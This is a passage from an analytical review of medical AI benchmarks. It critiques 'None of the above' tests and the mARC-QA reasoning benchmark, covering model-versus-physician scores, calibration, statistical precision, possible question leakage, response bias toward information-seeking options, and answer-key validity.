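In the clinician's check, NOTA was not the correct answer to 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because one of the remaining options was defensible. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that make no sense without their options, but these were only 14 of MedQA's 1,273. If the clinician's rate held for the rest, about 400 of their "None" answers would be doubtful. GPT-5-mini chose "None" for 72.4% of the questions, which must include some of the doubtful ones, so its score can't be a clean measure of either medical skill or caution.

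People also find questions harder when "None of the above" is an option. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* (Klapproth, 2025) compared three versions of a test taken by 128 students, with "None of the above" as the correct answer, as a wrong answer, or absent. Including the option made the test harder but did not significantly change how well it separated strong students from weak ones. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a theoretical analysis, also concludes that the option makes questions harder and describes this as consistent with nearly all published experiments.

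A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model matches patterns, unless students who lose marks are doing the same. Testing a group of physicians on both versions of the 68 questions would help. If they lost 5 points, Llama's 38-point loss would be strong evidence of pattern matching, but if they lost 20, DeepSeek-R1 would have lost fewer points than the physicians.

In *ReMedQA*, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% of the MedQA questions correctly when it saw no options and had to write its own answer. It scored 72.4% when the correct answer was removed from the list and "None" became the right choice. So for at least 17.7% of the questions, it could produce the correct answer unaided but chose a wrong option when that answer was missing. Lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors. Either the model treated a listed option as good enough, or seeing the list changed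 the answer it would otherwise have given. The second possibility would matter in a clinic as well as an exam, because a doctor might ask a model to choose among three diagnoses that are all wrong.

The problem persists in newer models. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports how often models still answer a question after researchers remove the correct answer. On every benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of the models tested, but it still answered 17% of such questions about long reading passages and 54% of those in the image section of MedXpertQA, the specialist medical benchmark.

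Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as the gap between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its accuracy on the "None" version, and report that it generally grows with model size. Like the bias trap rate, this measure can mislead. If a larger model answers more of the original questions correctly but the same number of edited ones, its deficit grows even though it is no less cautious. The lack of progress on the edited questions is more worrying than the larger deficit.

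### Hiding the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also tested the models with the question hidden and only the four options shown, and the results help to explain these falls. Guessing would get 25% of the MedQA questions right, but GPT-5-mini got 44.1%, GPT-OSS-120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%. The options may contain clues, such as differences in style, or the models may remember some of the questions from training. In either case, replacing the correct option also removes a hint, which probably accounts for some of the fall in the NOTA tests.

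With the question still hidden, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini chose it 3.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 14.5%. Random choice would give 25%, so the models avoid this option even when they can't see the question. This makes sense in an exam, where "none" is rarely correct, but it puts the correct answer to a NOTA question at a disadvantage.

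Other wordings seem to have the same problem. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on questions about medical images without showing them the images, and replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, which suggests that the models dismissed "Unknown" as filler and chose among the remaining options.

Researchers could separate a model's avoidance of NOTA from poor reasoning by using Klapproth's design, testing each question with NOTA as the correct answer, with NOTA in place of a wrong answer, and without NOTA. A model that can tell when the correct answer is missing would do well on the first two versions, while one that avoids NOTA whatever the question would do well on the second and badly on the first.

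## How have models and physicians scored?

Unlike *MedEinst* and the NOTA tests, mARC-QA has scores from physicians, though only five. Kim and colleagues recruited three doctors in internal medicine, one in pediatrics and one in neurology, through a San Francisco medical center and a website for freelance scientists. They took the test online and had two hours for the 100 questions, or 72 seconds for each. Their average score was 66%.

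Each model took the same test 15 times. Where possible, the team set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. At that setting, a model picks the most probable token at every step, so 15 identical prompts would produce nearly identical answers. To get some variation, the team changed each patient's age by up to 10 days between runs, which makes no medical difference because none of the patients is an infant.

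The prompts also contained worked examples from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, to show the models how to write out their reasoning. Each model therefore saw ordinary exam questions before the test questions, much as Luchins's participants first worked through routine water-jar problems. This may have lowered the scores, and rerunning the test without the examples would be an easy way to check.

### The scores from 2025 and 2026

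In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Kim and colleagues report that the two best models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%. The journal version, from November 2025, adds DeepSeek's V3, which scored 50%, and R1, which scored 52%. Both versions give 19 December 2024 as the cut-off date for models, although DeepSeek released V3 a week later and R1 in January 2025. Most of the other models scored below 50%. Physicians scored statistically significantly higher than every model (*p* = 0.013 for R1).

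Three models built for medicine (Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron) scored lowest, at close to 0%, when guessing would give about 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to off-topic reasoning, so these scores are poor evidence of whether the familiar wrong answers misled the models.

In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported results for newer models, tested in the same way and at their highest reasoning settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75.1%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians'. The team evidently reused the physicians' results from the first study, since the average and the number of questions most physicians missed are identical.

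In May 2026, Warner and colleagues reported an average of 36.8% on mARC-QA across the 61 models in their Medmarks suite, some of which they ran in several configurations. An earlier release, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, gives 35.7% for 46 models. These averages are low partly because the suite includes many small models and only five large proprietary ones, so they do not contradict the 75%. The newest models in the suite came out around January 2026, and none of these scores comes from the best models available at the end of 2026.

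| Test-taker | Score on mARC-QA | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Five physicians | 66% | February 2025 |
| o1 | 48% | February 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75% | January 2026 |
| Average of 46 models (Sophont) | 36% | undated; includes a model from December 2025 |
| Average of 61 models (Warner and colleagues) | 37% | May 2026 |

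### Were the models too sure of themselves?

The 15 runs also provided a measure of confidence called sample consistency, which is higher when a model repeats the same answer more often. The simplest version is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model chooses option B in 12 of 15 runs, its confidence in B is 0.8. Another version uses entropy, which also reflects how the remaining answers are spread.

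The Brier score then compares confidence with results. (Zuo and colleagues used a Brier score for something else, the difficulty of a question for people.) For each question, it takes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with four questions:

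| Runs that agree | Confidence | Most common answer | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 1.0 | right | 0 |
| 15 of 15 | 1.0 | wrong | 1 |
| 9 of 15 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 9 of 15 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

The Brier score is 1.52/4, or 0.38. A model that answered half the questions correctly with a confidence of 0.5 each time would score better, at 0.25. The model in the table has an average confidence of 0.8 but is right only half the time, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

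Kim and colleagues found that the four best models they tested were all overconfident, and that smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were more so. Accuracy and Brier scores were much better on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions than on mARC-QA. A year later, Shidara and colleagues reported that newer reasoning models were generally better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Some overconfidence remained, particularly in smaller models.

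Part of that improvement follows from the higher accuracy. A model that always repeats its answer has a confidence of 1 on every question, so its Brier score equals its error rate. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, its Brier score falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even though its confidence is still 1 on the questions it gets wrong.

The temperature setting is another problem. At temperature zero, changing a patient's age by a few days is unlikely to change a model's answer, even when the model is uncertain, so the method tends to make models look overconfident. Users can't set the temperature of some reasoning models, including o1, which always run with some randomness. Their answers vary more, which by itself lowers their measured confidence. Running every model at the same non-zero temperature, where developers allow it, would make the comparison fairer.

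### How precise is 75%?

Shidara and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.1. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing results and measuring how much the average varies. An interval only 2.5 points wide makes sense if they resampled the 15 runs. In that case, it shows how much the score would vary if the same model took the same 100 questions again.

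Someone who wants to know how well the model handles this *kind* of question needs a different interval, since another 100 questions by the same writers would have given a different score. If each question counts as an independent draw, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.751 × 0.249/100) ≈ 0.043

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 67% to 84%.

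That interval is slightly too wide, because averaging 15 runs reduces the variation from questions the model answers inconsistently. This variation can be estimated from the published interval. Half of its width is 0.0125, which implies a standard deviation between runs of 0.0125/1.96 × √15, or about 0.025. With 100 questions, this corresponds to an average variance within questions of 100 × 0.025², or about 0.06. The total variance is 0.751 × 0.249, or about 0.19, which leaves 0.13 for differences between questions. The standard error is then √(0.13/100), or 0.036, and the interval runs from about 68% to 82%, which is still more than five times as wide as the published one.

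Even the 7-point margin assumes that the questions are independent, and a third of them come from only three ideas. If answers within each of those three groups had a correlation of 0.2, a modest figure made up for illustration, the margin would grow to between 9 and 10 points.

The order of the answer options also affects the scores. Warner and colleagues ran the test once with the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Grok 4's highest and lowest scores differed by 11 points across these runs, but by only 2 when they repeated the test with a fixed order. The gap fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A range from a few runs is a rough measure, but if shuffling the options can move a leading model's score by 5 or even 11 points, changing the patients' ages captures only a small part of the variation.

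### Are the best models level with physicians?

The physicians' average is less certain than the models' scores because there were only five physicians. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the standard deviation among individual physicians was about 12 points (5.3 × √5). Shidara and colleagues give a bootstrap interval of 55% to 75%, but bootstrapping with five people tends to make intervals too narrow. The usual formula for small samples multiplies the standard error by 2.78 and gives 51% to 81%.

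This affects both studies. In the first study's own test, the 14-point gap between the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 was significant, but a simple *t*-test of whether other physicians would also beat R1's score of 52% gives *p* ≈ 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The first study is therefore stronger evidence that these five doctors did better than the models of the time than that doctors in general would.

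In the second study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9 points more than the physicians. The difference was not significant, but the study may have had too little data to detect a real difference. Allowing only for the small number of physicians, the difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in the physicians' favour to 24 in the model's. That interval is far too wide to establish equivalence, although Shidara and colleagues conclude that the strongest models perform "on par with humans". To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero.

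Claude Opus 4.1 seems likely to do at least as well on these questions as doctors who have 72 seconds for each. The data don't show how the doctors would have done with more time.

How many questions would it take to detect a 5-point difference between two models? If both answer the same questions, the number is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − δ²)/δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy, 0.05, and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. The factor 7.84 comes from the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If one model scores 75%, the other scores 70%, and *d* is 25%, the comparison needs about 780 questions. If *d* is 15%, it needs about 460. If the models answered different sets of questions, each would need about 1,250.

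With 100 questions and *d* at a quarter, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is between 13 and 14 points. mARC-QA is therefore large enough to distinguish Claude Opus 4.1 from DeepSeek-R1, but too small to rank models that score within a few points of each other. A comparison with physicians would need more physicians, even if questions were added. If physicians' scores vary as much as these five did, detecting a 5-point gap between their average and a model's score would take about 45 physicians.

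### The questions that physicians missed

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues call these questions the human-miss set and use them partly to defend their answer keys. The physicians' accuracy was 36% on these questions and 73% on the other 80.

Both studies also compare the models with the physicians on this set. A model counts as confidently correct on a question if it is right in at least 11 of its 15 runs, and confidently incorrect if it is right in at most four. DeepSeek-R1 was confidently correct on 45% of the set and confidently incorrect on 40%, compared with 55% and 25% for Claude Opus 4.1. Shidara and colleagues report that the five best models were confidently correct on 55% to 70%, and take this as a sign that such models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people.

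The comparison is unfair to the physicians. A question enters the set only if no more than two of the five got it right, so their accuracy there cannot exceed 40%, whatever their ability. Nothing puts a similar ceiling on a model. DeepSeek-R1 shows how much this matters:

| | Physicians | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 66% | 52% |
| The 20 questions most physicians missed | 36% | 51% |
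| The other 80 questions | 73% | about 52% |

R1 did about equally well on both groups of questions. It trailed the physicians by 14 points overall but led by 15 on the human-miss set, because the questions in that set were chosen for the physicians' poor performance on them.

Luck alone could have produced a set like this. Suppose that all 100 questions are equally difficult and that each physician has a 66% chance of answering any of them correctly. The chance that at least three of five get a given question wrong is

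10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22

so about 22 questions would end up in the set, and the physicians' accuracy on them would be about 35%. The actual figures are 20 questions and 36%. The questions surely do differ in difficulty, and the physicians differed in skill or effort, but the published totals look much like what chance would give without any of that.

Which questions are in the set also depends on very few answers. In the first study, Kim and colleagues note that four or more of the five physicians missed only three of the questions. On the other 17, three physicians were wrong and two were right, so the question would have been left out if one more had answered correctly. If the questions in the set are no harder than the rest, a sixth physician of average ability would score about 66% on them, and a model with the same score would not have avoided a mistake that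 people typically make.

To make the comparison fair, researchers could use one group of physicians' answers to identify the difficult questions, then give those questions to the models and a second group of physicians. Choosing the questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had missed would create the opposite bias and make the physicians look better than they are.

### Why did the scores rise?

The best published score rose from 52% to 75% between the two studies. That 23-point gain on 100 questions is too large to be luck, even with the wider intervals. The newer models may reason better, be larger, or have seen the questions, which have been public since February 2025.

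Shidara and colleagues attribute the new reasoning models' higher scores to better reasoning. These models do much better than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o, but the non-reasoning models are mostly older, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of everything else that changed in a year.

The two DeepSeek models allow a cleaner comparison, which gives less support to this explanation. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3 to reason, so both have the same size and basic knowledge. R1 scored 52% and V3 50%, so at the start of 2025 training a model to reason made almost no difference on these questions. Similarly, o1 did no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model. If reasoning explains the later rise, the training must have improved a great deal after early 2025.

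Results from Medmarks make this plausible. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. A higher setting makes a model write more before answering, without adding parameters or memorized test material. Warner and colleagues found that higher settings improved results on almost every benchmark, and mARC-QA is not among the exceptions they name. Their overall measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Between the low and high settings, it rose from 0.552 to 0.587 for the larger gpt-oss and from 0.482 to 0.536 for the smaller. This is the best evidence that more reasoning helps, although the figures cover the whole suite and do not show how many points it adds on mARC-QA.

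Larger models also tend to score higher, but less consistently. In the first study, by Kim and colleagues, scores generally improved with size among the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models. But the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did worse than the one with 70 billion, possibly because the team ran the larger one in a compressed form. Across Medmarks, the average win rate rises steadily from 0.373 for the smallest models to 0.546 for the largest that fit on a single machine. Even so, Qwen3 4B Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, beats the average of models two to four times its size. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Opus 4.1, so outsiders can't tell how much of its score comes from scale.

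Prior exposure to the questions is the most troubling explanation for the newer scores, because it would make them meaningless as a measure of reasoning. In February 2025, Kim and colleagues put all 100 questions on GitHub, a public site for code and data. Their paper prints three of them in full, marks the correct answers and explains why the models' answers were wrong. Two of the three are about the boy with the amputated arm and the man without a brain. Shidara and colleagues use the boy's case and a version of the missing-brain case to illustrate how well newer models reason, but these are the cases whose solutions a model is most likely to have read. A model that had learned from the missing-brain explanation could also apply it to the other missing-brain questions in the dataset.

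For some models, the training dates are evidence against exposure. According to the developers, GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in January 2025, before the questions appeared. Both models did about as well as the physicians. Claude Opus 4.1, the top scorer, is less certain because Anthropic says its training data ends in March 2025. These dates refer mainly to the first and largest stage of training, and developers may add newer material later. Shidara and colleagues report no check for exposure.

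Results on another benchmark show how large the effect might be. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write data for AI developers, tested models on 200 held-out image questions that extend MedXpertQA. Five recent models scored 12 to 21 points lower on them than on the public set. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, fell from 83.5% to 62.7%. The new questions may be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests no longer measure models well. The MedXpertQA questions had also been public for much longer when those models were trained than mARC-QA had been when Claude Opus 4.1 was trained. If Claude Opus 4.1's mARC-QA score were inflated by the same amount, its real accuracy would be between 54% and 63%, below the physicians' average but above R1's score.

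Better reasoning is probably the main cause of the rise, since it is the only one of the three supported by comparisons between otherwise identical models, and GPT-5.1 did well on questions that appeared after its stated cut-off. But the evidence is far from conclusive, and a fairly cheap experiment would help. The team could write 100 new questions in the same way, keep them private, and give them to both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Testing R1, the older model, would show whether the new questions are harder than the old ones. If R1 still scored about 52% and Claude fell well below 75%, the likely reason would be Claude's exposure to the old questions.

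## Does a wrong answer show inflexible reasoning?

New private questions would show whether the best models had seen the old ones, but not why a model gets a question wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to inflexible reasoning. They do not set out their argument in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Each question contains a familiar cue that brings a default rule to mind, and a detail that makes the rule inapplicable.
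2. At least one wrong option is what the default rule recommends.
3. The correct answer requires only knowledge that medical schools teach widely and early, and the models have that knowledge.
4. A model that has the knowledge and reasons flexibly will usually choose the correct answer.
5. The models often choose a wrong one.
6. The models therefore reason inflexibly, keeping to patterns they learned in training.

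The argument depends mostly on step 4. A model could have the knowledge, reason flexibly and still be marked wrong because it missed a detail, took an absurd detail for a mistake, or answered in a form that the grading program could not read. It might also have learned from exams that asking for more information is never the right answer.

The first two steps are also uncertain. *ptb marc*, a public copy of the 100 questions on Hugging Face, includes five questions whose options are dosing timetables for three drugs, and three counting puzzles about stones in a torn gallbladder or bladder. A model that misses these may simply be bad at scheduling or counting. Kim and colleagues also report each model's accuracy, but not how many of its errors were the familiar wrong answer.

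Kim and colleagues vary in how strongly they word this claim. In the introduction they describe failures "potentially linked to inflexibility", while in the discussion they write that the failures "demonstrate" the Einstellung effect in models. In the first version of the paper they went further and wrote that the results indicate "a lack of human-like cognitive flexibility", a phrase they dropped from the journal version. In the journal version they added that many of the errors probably reflect the lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work that would rule out the impossible. That is a different fault from inflexibility, because a model could readily give up familiar patterns and still give physically impossible answers.

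### Content validity and construct validity

Kim and colleagues concede that expert review of their questions supports content validity but not construct validity, and they leave formal construct validation to future work. The first version of their paper does not include this concession. A year later, Shidara and colleagues made the same concession and also left the validation to future work.

Content validity means that experts agree the questions cover suitable material. The three physicians' vote on each question is evidence of this. Construct validity means that the score measures the ability it is supposed to measure, in this case flexible reasoning. The psychologist Samuel Messick, who gave the standard account of validity, treated it as a judgement about what a score means, and counted expert review as only one of several kinds of evidence for that judgement. In his account, a test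 can fail by leaving out part of the ability, or by giving scores that depend on something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A test meant to measure only mathematics has the second fault if it is written in difficult English.

Two papers from 2025 apply these ideas to language models. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and recommended, among other things, that a benchmark should measure the intended ability and nothing else. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa and colleagues argued that medical benchmarks need the kind of validation that psychologists expect of their tests. Ahmed Alaa also co-authored both mARC-QA studies, so that team knows this validation is missing.

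Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. If mARC-QA measures flexibility, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests with misleading cues, such as the altered Monty Hall problem, than with scores on ordinary exams. Warner and colleagues have already run 61 models on both mARC-QA and MedQA, so the comparison with ordinary exams needs no new experiment. If the two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, mARC-QA would probably be measuring general ability.

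### Missing knowledge and missed details

Kim and colleagues used only basic material to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of wrong answers. They could also point out that the best models answer more than 90% of licensing questions correctly. This is a good argument for most of the questions, but the physicians voted on what a graduate would know, which may differ from what a model knows.

Researchers can check whether a wrong answer shows inflexible reasoning by asking the model for each relevant fact separately. In one question, doctors suspect a stroke in a man who is taking vecuronium, and the correct answer is to discuss his medicines with the team. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, so it can mimic some signs of a stroke. A model that can explain what the drug does but still chooses a brain scan has failed to apply that fact. If most errors disappear once researchers exclude questions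 that depend on a fact the model can't supply, then missing knowledge was the main cause.

A model may also have all the relevant knowledge but miss the decisive detail in the question. GPT-4o's answer about the man without a brain mentions "the patient's condition" but never the missing brain, so that error could be an oversight. Its answer about the man on the space station mentions that his blood pressure is normally low, so it can't have missed that detail.

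It is debatable whether overlooking a detail counts as evidence against inflexible reasoning. In the chess experiments, the familiar idea kept players looking at the wrong squares, so missing the decisive detail was part of the Einstellung effect. The oversight is a rival explanation only if the familiar cue did not cause it. Researchers could test this by replacing the anticoagulant with a harmless drug and asking whether a head scan could find a brain bleed. If a model still overlooks the missing brain, the problem is in how it reads the question. If it notices the missing brain only when the anticoagulant is gone, the cue caused the oversight.

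Changing the text in this way needs a control for length, such as the one Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*. They removed the options from 512 MedQA cases and added ten medically irrelevant sentences to each. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. When they replaced every character of the added sentences with a blank space, accuracy was 39.0%, so the drop seems to come from the meaning of the sentences. Mixtral 8x7B lost 5.6 points with the sentences and less than 1 with the blanks. The control is imperfect because many models encode a run of spaces as only a few tokens. Neutral sentences would be a better match.

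The best argument against the oversight explanation is that the stems are short. The stem about the missing brain has about 75 words and mentions the absence in three different ways. The larger models that Cai and colleagues tested, such as DeepSeek-R1, lost relatively little accuracy even with ten irrelevant sentences. A strong model is unlikely to miss such a prominent detail unless something else in the stem interferes.

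### Premises that look like mistakes

A doctor who read that a patient had no brain but was lethargic would assume the notes contained an error. A model might do the same and answer the nearest sensible question, in which the patient has a brain. This would be a reasonable way to handle real medical records, which contain plenty of errors, and it has little to do with inflexible reasoning.

Kim and colleagues could reply that a test-taker has to accept what the stem states. They admit that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients, and say that they want to expose failures, not imitate practice. A stronger reply applies to questions whose correct answer is to get more information. Someone who suspects an error in the notes should want to check them, which should make them more likely to choose that answer. The objection is stronger when the correct answer is a specific action, such as opening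 the zipper on a man's mouth.

One way to test whether models are reasoning inflexibly or rejecting absurd premises is to add a sentence to the prompt stating that every detail is accurate, however strange. Another test could compare existing results for the dataset's ordinary and absurd cases. The ordinary cases include a patient with a glass eye and unequal pupils, and another with a high voice after inhaling helium. The absurd ones include a patient with a mechanical third ear and another whose body is upside down. Models that mainly reject absurd premises should do much worse on the absurd cases, while inflexible models should fail on both kinds.

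### Answers that a program cannot read

Medalpaca and the two Meditron models had near-zero scores, far too low to be explained by random guessing. A test-taker who guessed at random among five options would get two or fewer of the 100 questions right less than once in ten million attempts.

A perfectly inflexible model would also score 0%, because it would choose the familiar wrong answer every time. The score alone can't distinguish that model from one that never gives a readable answer. The off-topic reasoning of these three models suggests that they scored 0% because they gave no readable answers.

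The problem is common enough that Warner and colleagues wrote a new grading program for their suite. In early experiments, models chose the correct option but received no credit because of their formatting. Small models and models with extra medical training made formatting errors most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. The new program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both, and ignores differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing.

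To rule out this explanation, a study should report how many runs produced no readable answer and which options the model chose in the rest. The explanation is unlikely to undermine the main conclusion, which is based on models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose published errors are clear choices of a wrong option.

### A bias for or against asking

Response bias is a tendency to prefer or avoid a certain kind of answer, whatever the question. It is the most serious of the rival explanations because 53% of the questions offer the option of seeking more information. Kim and colleagues do not report how often that option is correct, but it is possible to count in the copy of the dataset:

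| What the option offers | Questions with the option | Questions in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| More history, examination or clinical data | 22 | 22 |
| Rechecking, re-examining, asking the team or checking a device | 22 | 22 |
| "None of these", "unclear" or "I don't know" | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 53 | 53 |

The total matches the published figure, so these are probably the questions behind it, although the paper does not list them. By this count, the option is correct every time it appears. A few wrong options also involve gathering information, but they name a particular test, such as the laboratory studies in three questions about injured patients.

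A test-taker who always chose the information-seeking option would therefore get 53 questions right without reading the stems, one more than DeepSeek-R1's average. Guessing on the other 47 would add about 9, for a total of 62%, close to the physicians' 66%. Even if only the 22 explicit requests for clinical information count, the test-taker would score about 38%.

The rest of the dataset has similar regularities. Oxygen is the correct answer in all 18 questions that offer it, and inserting an intravenous line is correct in five others. A test-taker who chose the information-seeking option if there was one, otherwise oxygen, and otherwise the intravenous line would score 76% before guessing on the remaining questions, about one percentage point more than Claude Opus 4.1. Always answering D would score 33%, but Warner and colleagues removed that advantage by shuffling the options.

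These rules come from reading the answer key, so nobody could know them in advance. But a model that generally prefers simple, cautious first steps would roughly follow them by accident. This could be checked by showing models the options without the stems, as Cocchieri and colleagues did with other medical questions. If a model still scored 60%, most of its success would have little to do with reasoning about the patient.

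The opposite bias could explain the low scores. A model that never chose the information-seeking option could score at most 47%, and the best early models scored between 48% and 52%. A model trained on thousands of ordinary exam questions might well learn to always commit to an answer, and the worked exam questions in the prompts could have strengthened that tendency.

A change in this one habit could even account for the rise in scores between the two studies. Let *q* be the share of the 53 questions in which a model chooses the information-seeking option, and *a* its accuracy on the other 47. Its score is

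0.53*q* + 0.47*a*

If *a* stays at 60%, a *q* of 45% gives a score of 52%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's, and a *q* of 88% gives 75%, the same as Claude Opus 4.1's. Shidara and colleagues observe that the top models avoid the traps by choosing to seek additional information, and take this as a sign of flexibility. But a model that was more likely to choose that option in *any* question would get the same result.

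To tell the two apart, psychologists would use signal detection theory. The hit rate *H* is how often the test-taker chooses the option when it is correct, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often they choose it when it is wrong. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two situations apart, is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Suppose the older model has a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.5. If the newer model reaches 88% only because it is more willing to ask, *d*′ stays at 1.5 and false alarms rise to about 37%. If it still has only 5% false alarms, *d*′ is 2.8 and it has become much better at judging when to ask. (This treats each question as a choice between asking and not asking, which simplifies a question with five options.) In mARC-QA,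 *F* is impossible to measure, because no question offers the option as a wrong answer.

A good reply is that the option tests whether a model notices missing information, and a model that commits to an answer out of habit fails that test. The habit could even count as an Einstellung effect, since it means applying a method that works on ordinary exams to questions that require another. But this would be a different explanation of the error, because the model would be stuck on the conventions of exams rather than on medical associations such as the one between anticoagulants and brain bleeds. A single sentence in the prompt telling the model that it may ask for more information might then fix the problem, which would be easy to test.

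Another approach is to remove the option to seek more information and let the model ask its own questions. MEDIQ's finding that models are poor at asking supports the rival explanation, since a model that seldom asks will do badly on mARC-QA with or without a misleading cue. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) built 1,152 interactive cases, modelled on medical students' oral exams, in which the model must seek out the findings itself. If a model asked sensible questions there but avoided the option in mARC-QA, the problem would be with the option rather than with asking. A model that asked for very little in either would have a general tendency not to ask.

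Response bias also complicates the comparison with physicians. The physicians took all 100 questions in a single test, so they could have noticed a pattern across nine similar questions about patients without a brain, each with a sensible-looking option to find out more. The models presumably received each question in a separate prompt, so they couldn't have used that pattern. Some of the physicians' early lead may therefore have come from learning how the test worked.

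### The invented blood pressure cuff

A model's written reasoning seems to show more directly why it went wrong. The best example is the question about the boy with one amputated arm, where o1 chose the forehead and mentioned special cuffs that do not exist. That question is not in the public copy of the dataset, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the questions behind o1's 48%.

Kim and colleagues explain the error in two ways. They suggest that o1 followed the common pattern of rechecking a doubtful measurement. They also write that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same question confirms that the error came from the false belief about the forehead. These explanations partly conflict. If a model's answer really depends on the assumption that the cuff exists, rechecking is a sensible choice and the error is factual. If the model would have chosen to recheck whatever the facts were,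 its claim about the cuff only rationalizes that choice.

The order of steps in o1's answer fits the second explanation slightly better. o1 first argues that the blood pressure reading is unreliable and that an accurate one has to come next. It then picks the forehead as the option that "corresponds to" this plan. It mentions special cuffs only afterwards, in a list of alternative sites that begins with the leg and the thigh. So the plan to measure somewhere else was reasonable, and the invented cuff made the only matching option look possible.

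A third possibility is that a model errs by trusting the question too much. It might infer from the option itself that the measurement is possible, because exam writers seldom list actions that nobody can perform. Devices that measure oxygen saturation on the forehead exist, which would make the inference easier.

The order of the text is weak evidence, however, because the published text is only o1's answer to the user. OpenAI hides the longer reasoning that comes first, where o1 may have mentioned the cuff before choosing an answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is public, so it is the better case to examine, but even a complete written record may not show what determined the answer. In the example from Hong and colleagues, a model called a remark about a parrot a red herring but then relied on it.

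Experiments could reveal more than reading the text. Researchers could ask each model, in a fresh conversation, whether a cuff can measure blood pressure on the forehead. If it reliably answers no, it produced the false claim to fit the question. If it answers yes, it was wrong about the equipment, and its answer to the benchmark question is weak evidence about its flexibility. Researchers could also offer an even less plausible site, such as the boy's ear, and see whether the model invents another device. With an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, they could replace the false sentence in its reasoning with a true one and let it continue. If it still chose the forehead, the false belief did not cause the choice.

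The same caution applies when the reasoning looks good. Kim and colleagues inspected DeepSeek-R1's explanations for the nine questions that it answered confidently and correctly but most physicians missed, and found that it appeared to take the details in the stem into account. Shidara and colleagues treat GPT-5.1's rejection of the forehead as evidence of flexible reasoning. The explanations are consistent with flexible reasoning, and a sound argument that leads to the right answer is better evidence than the answer alone. But a model that tends to choose the most cautious option could also choose it for that reason and then write a sound argument for it. Changing the question so that the cautious option is wrong would directly test whether the model is doing this.

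## Are the answer keys right, and can models help write new questions?

All of these explanations assume that the key is correct. When it isn't, a model that reasons well loses the mark for giving the better answer, and studying its reasoning won't explain the "error". Any large set of exam questions is likely to include a few miskeyed ones, in which the keyed option is not the best answer. The harm they do depends largely on how a benchmark's authors select its questions.

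### How selecting for difficulty collects wrong keys

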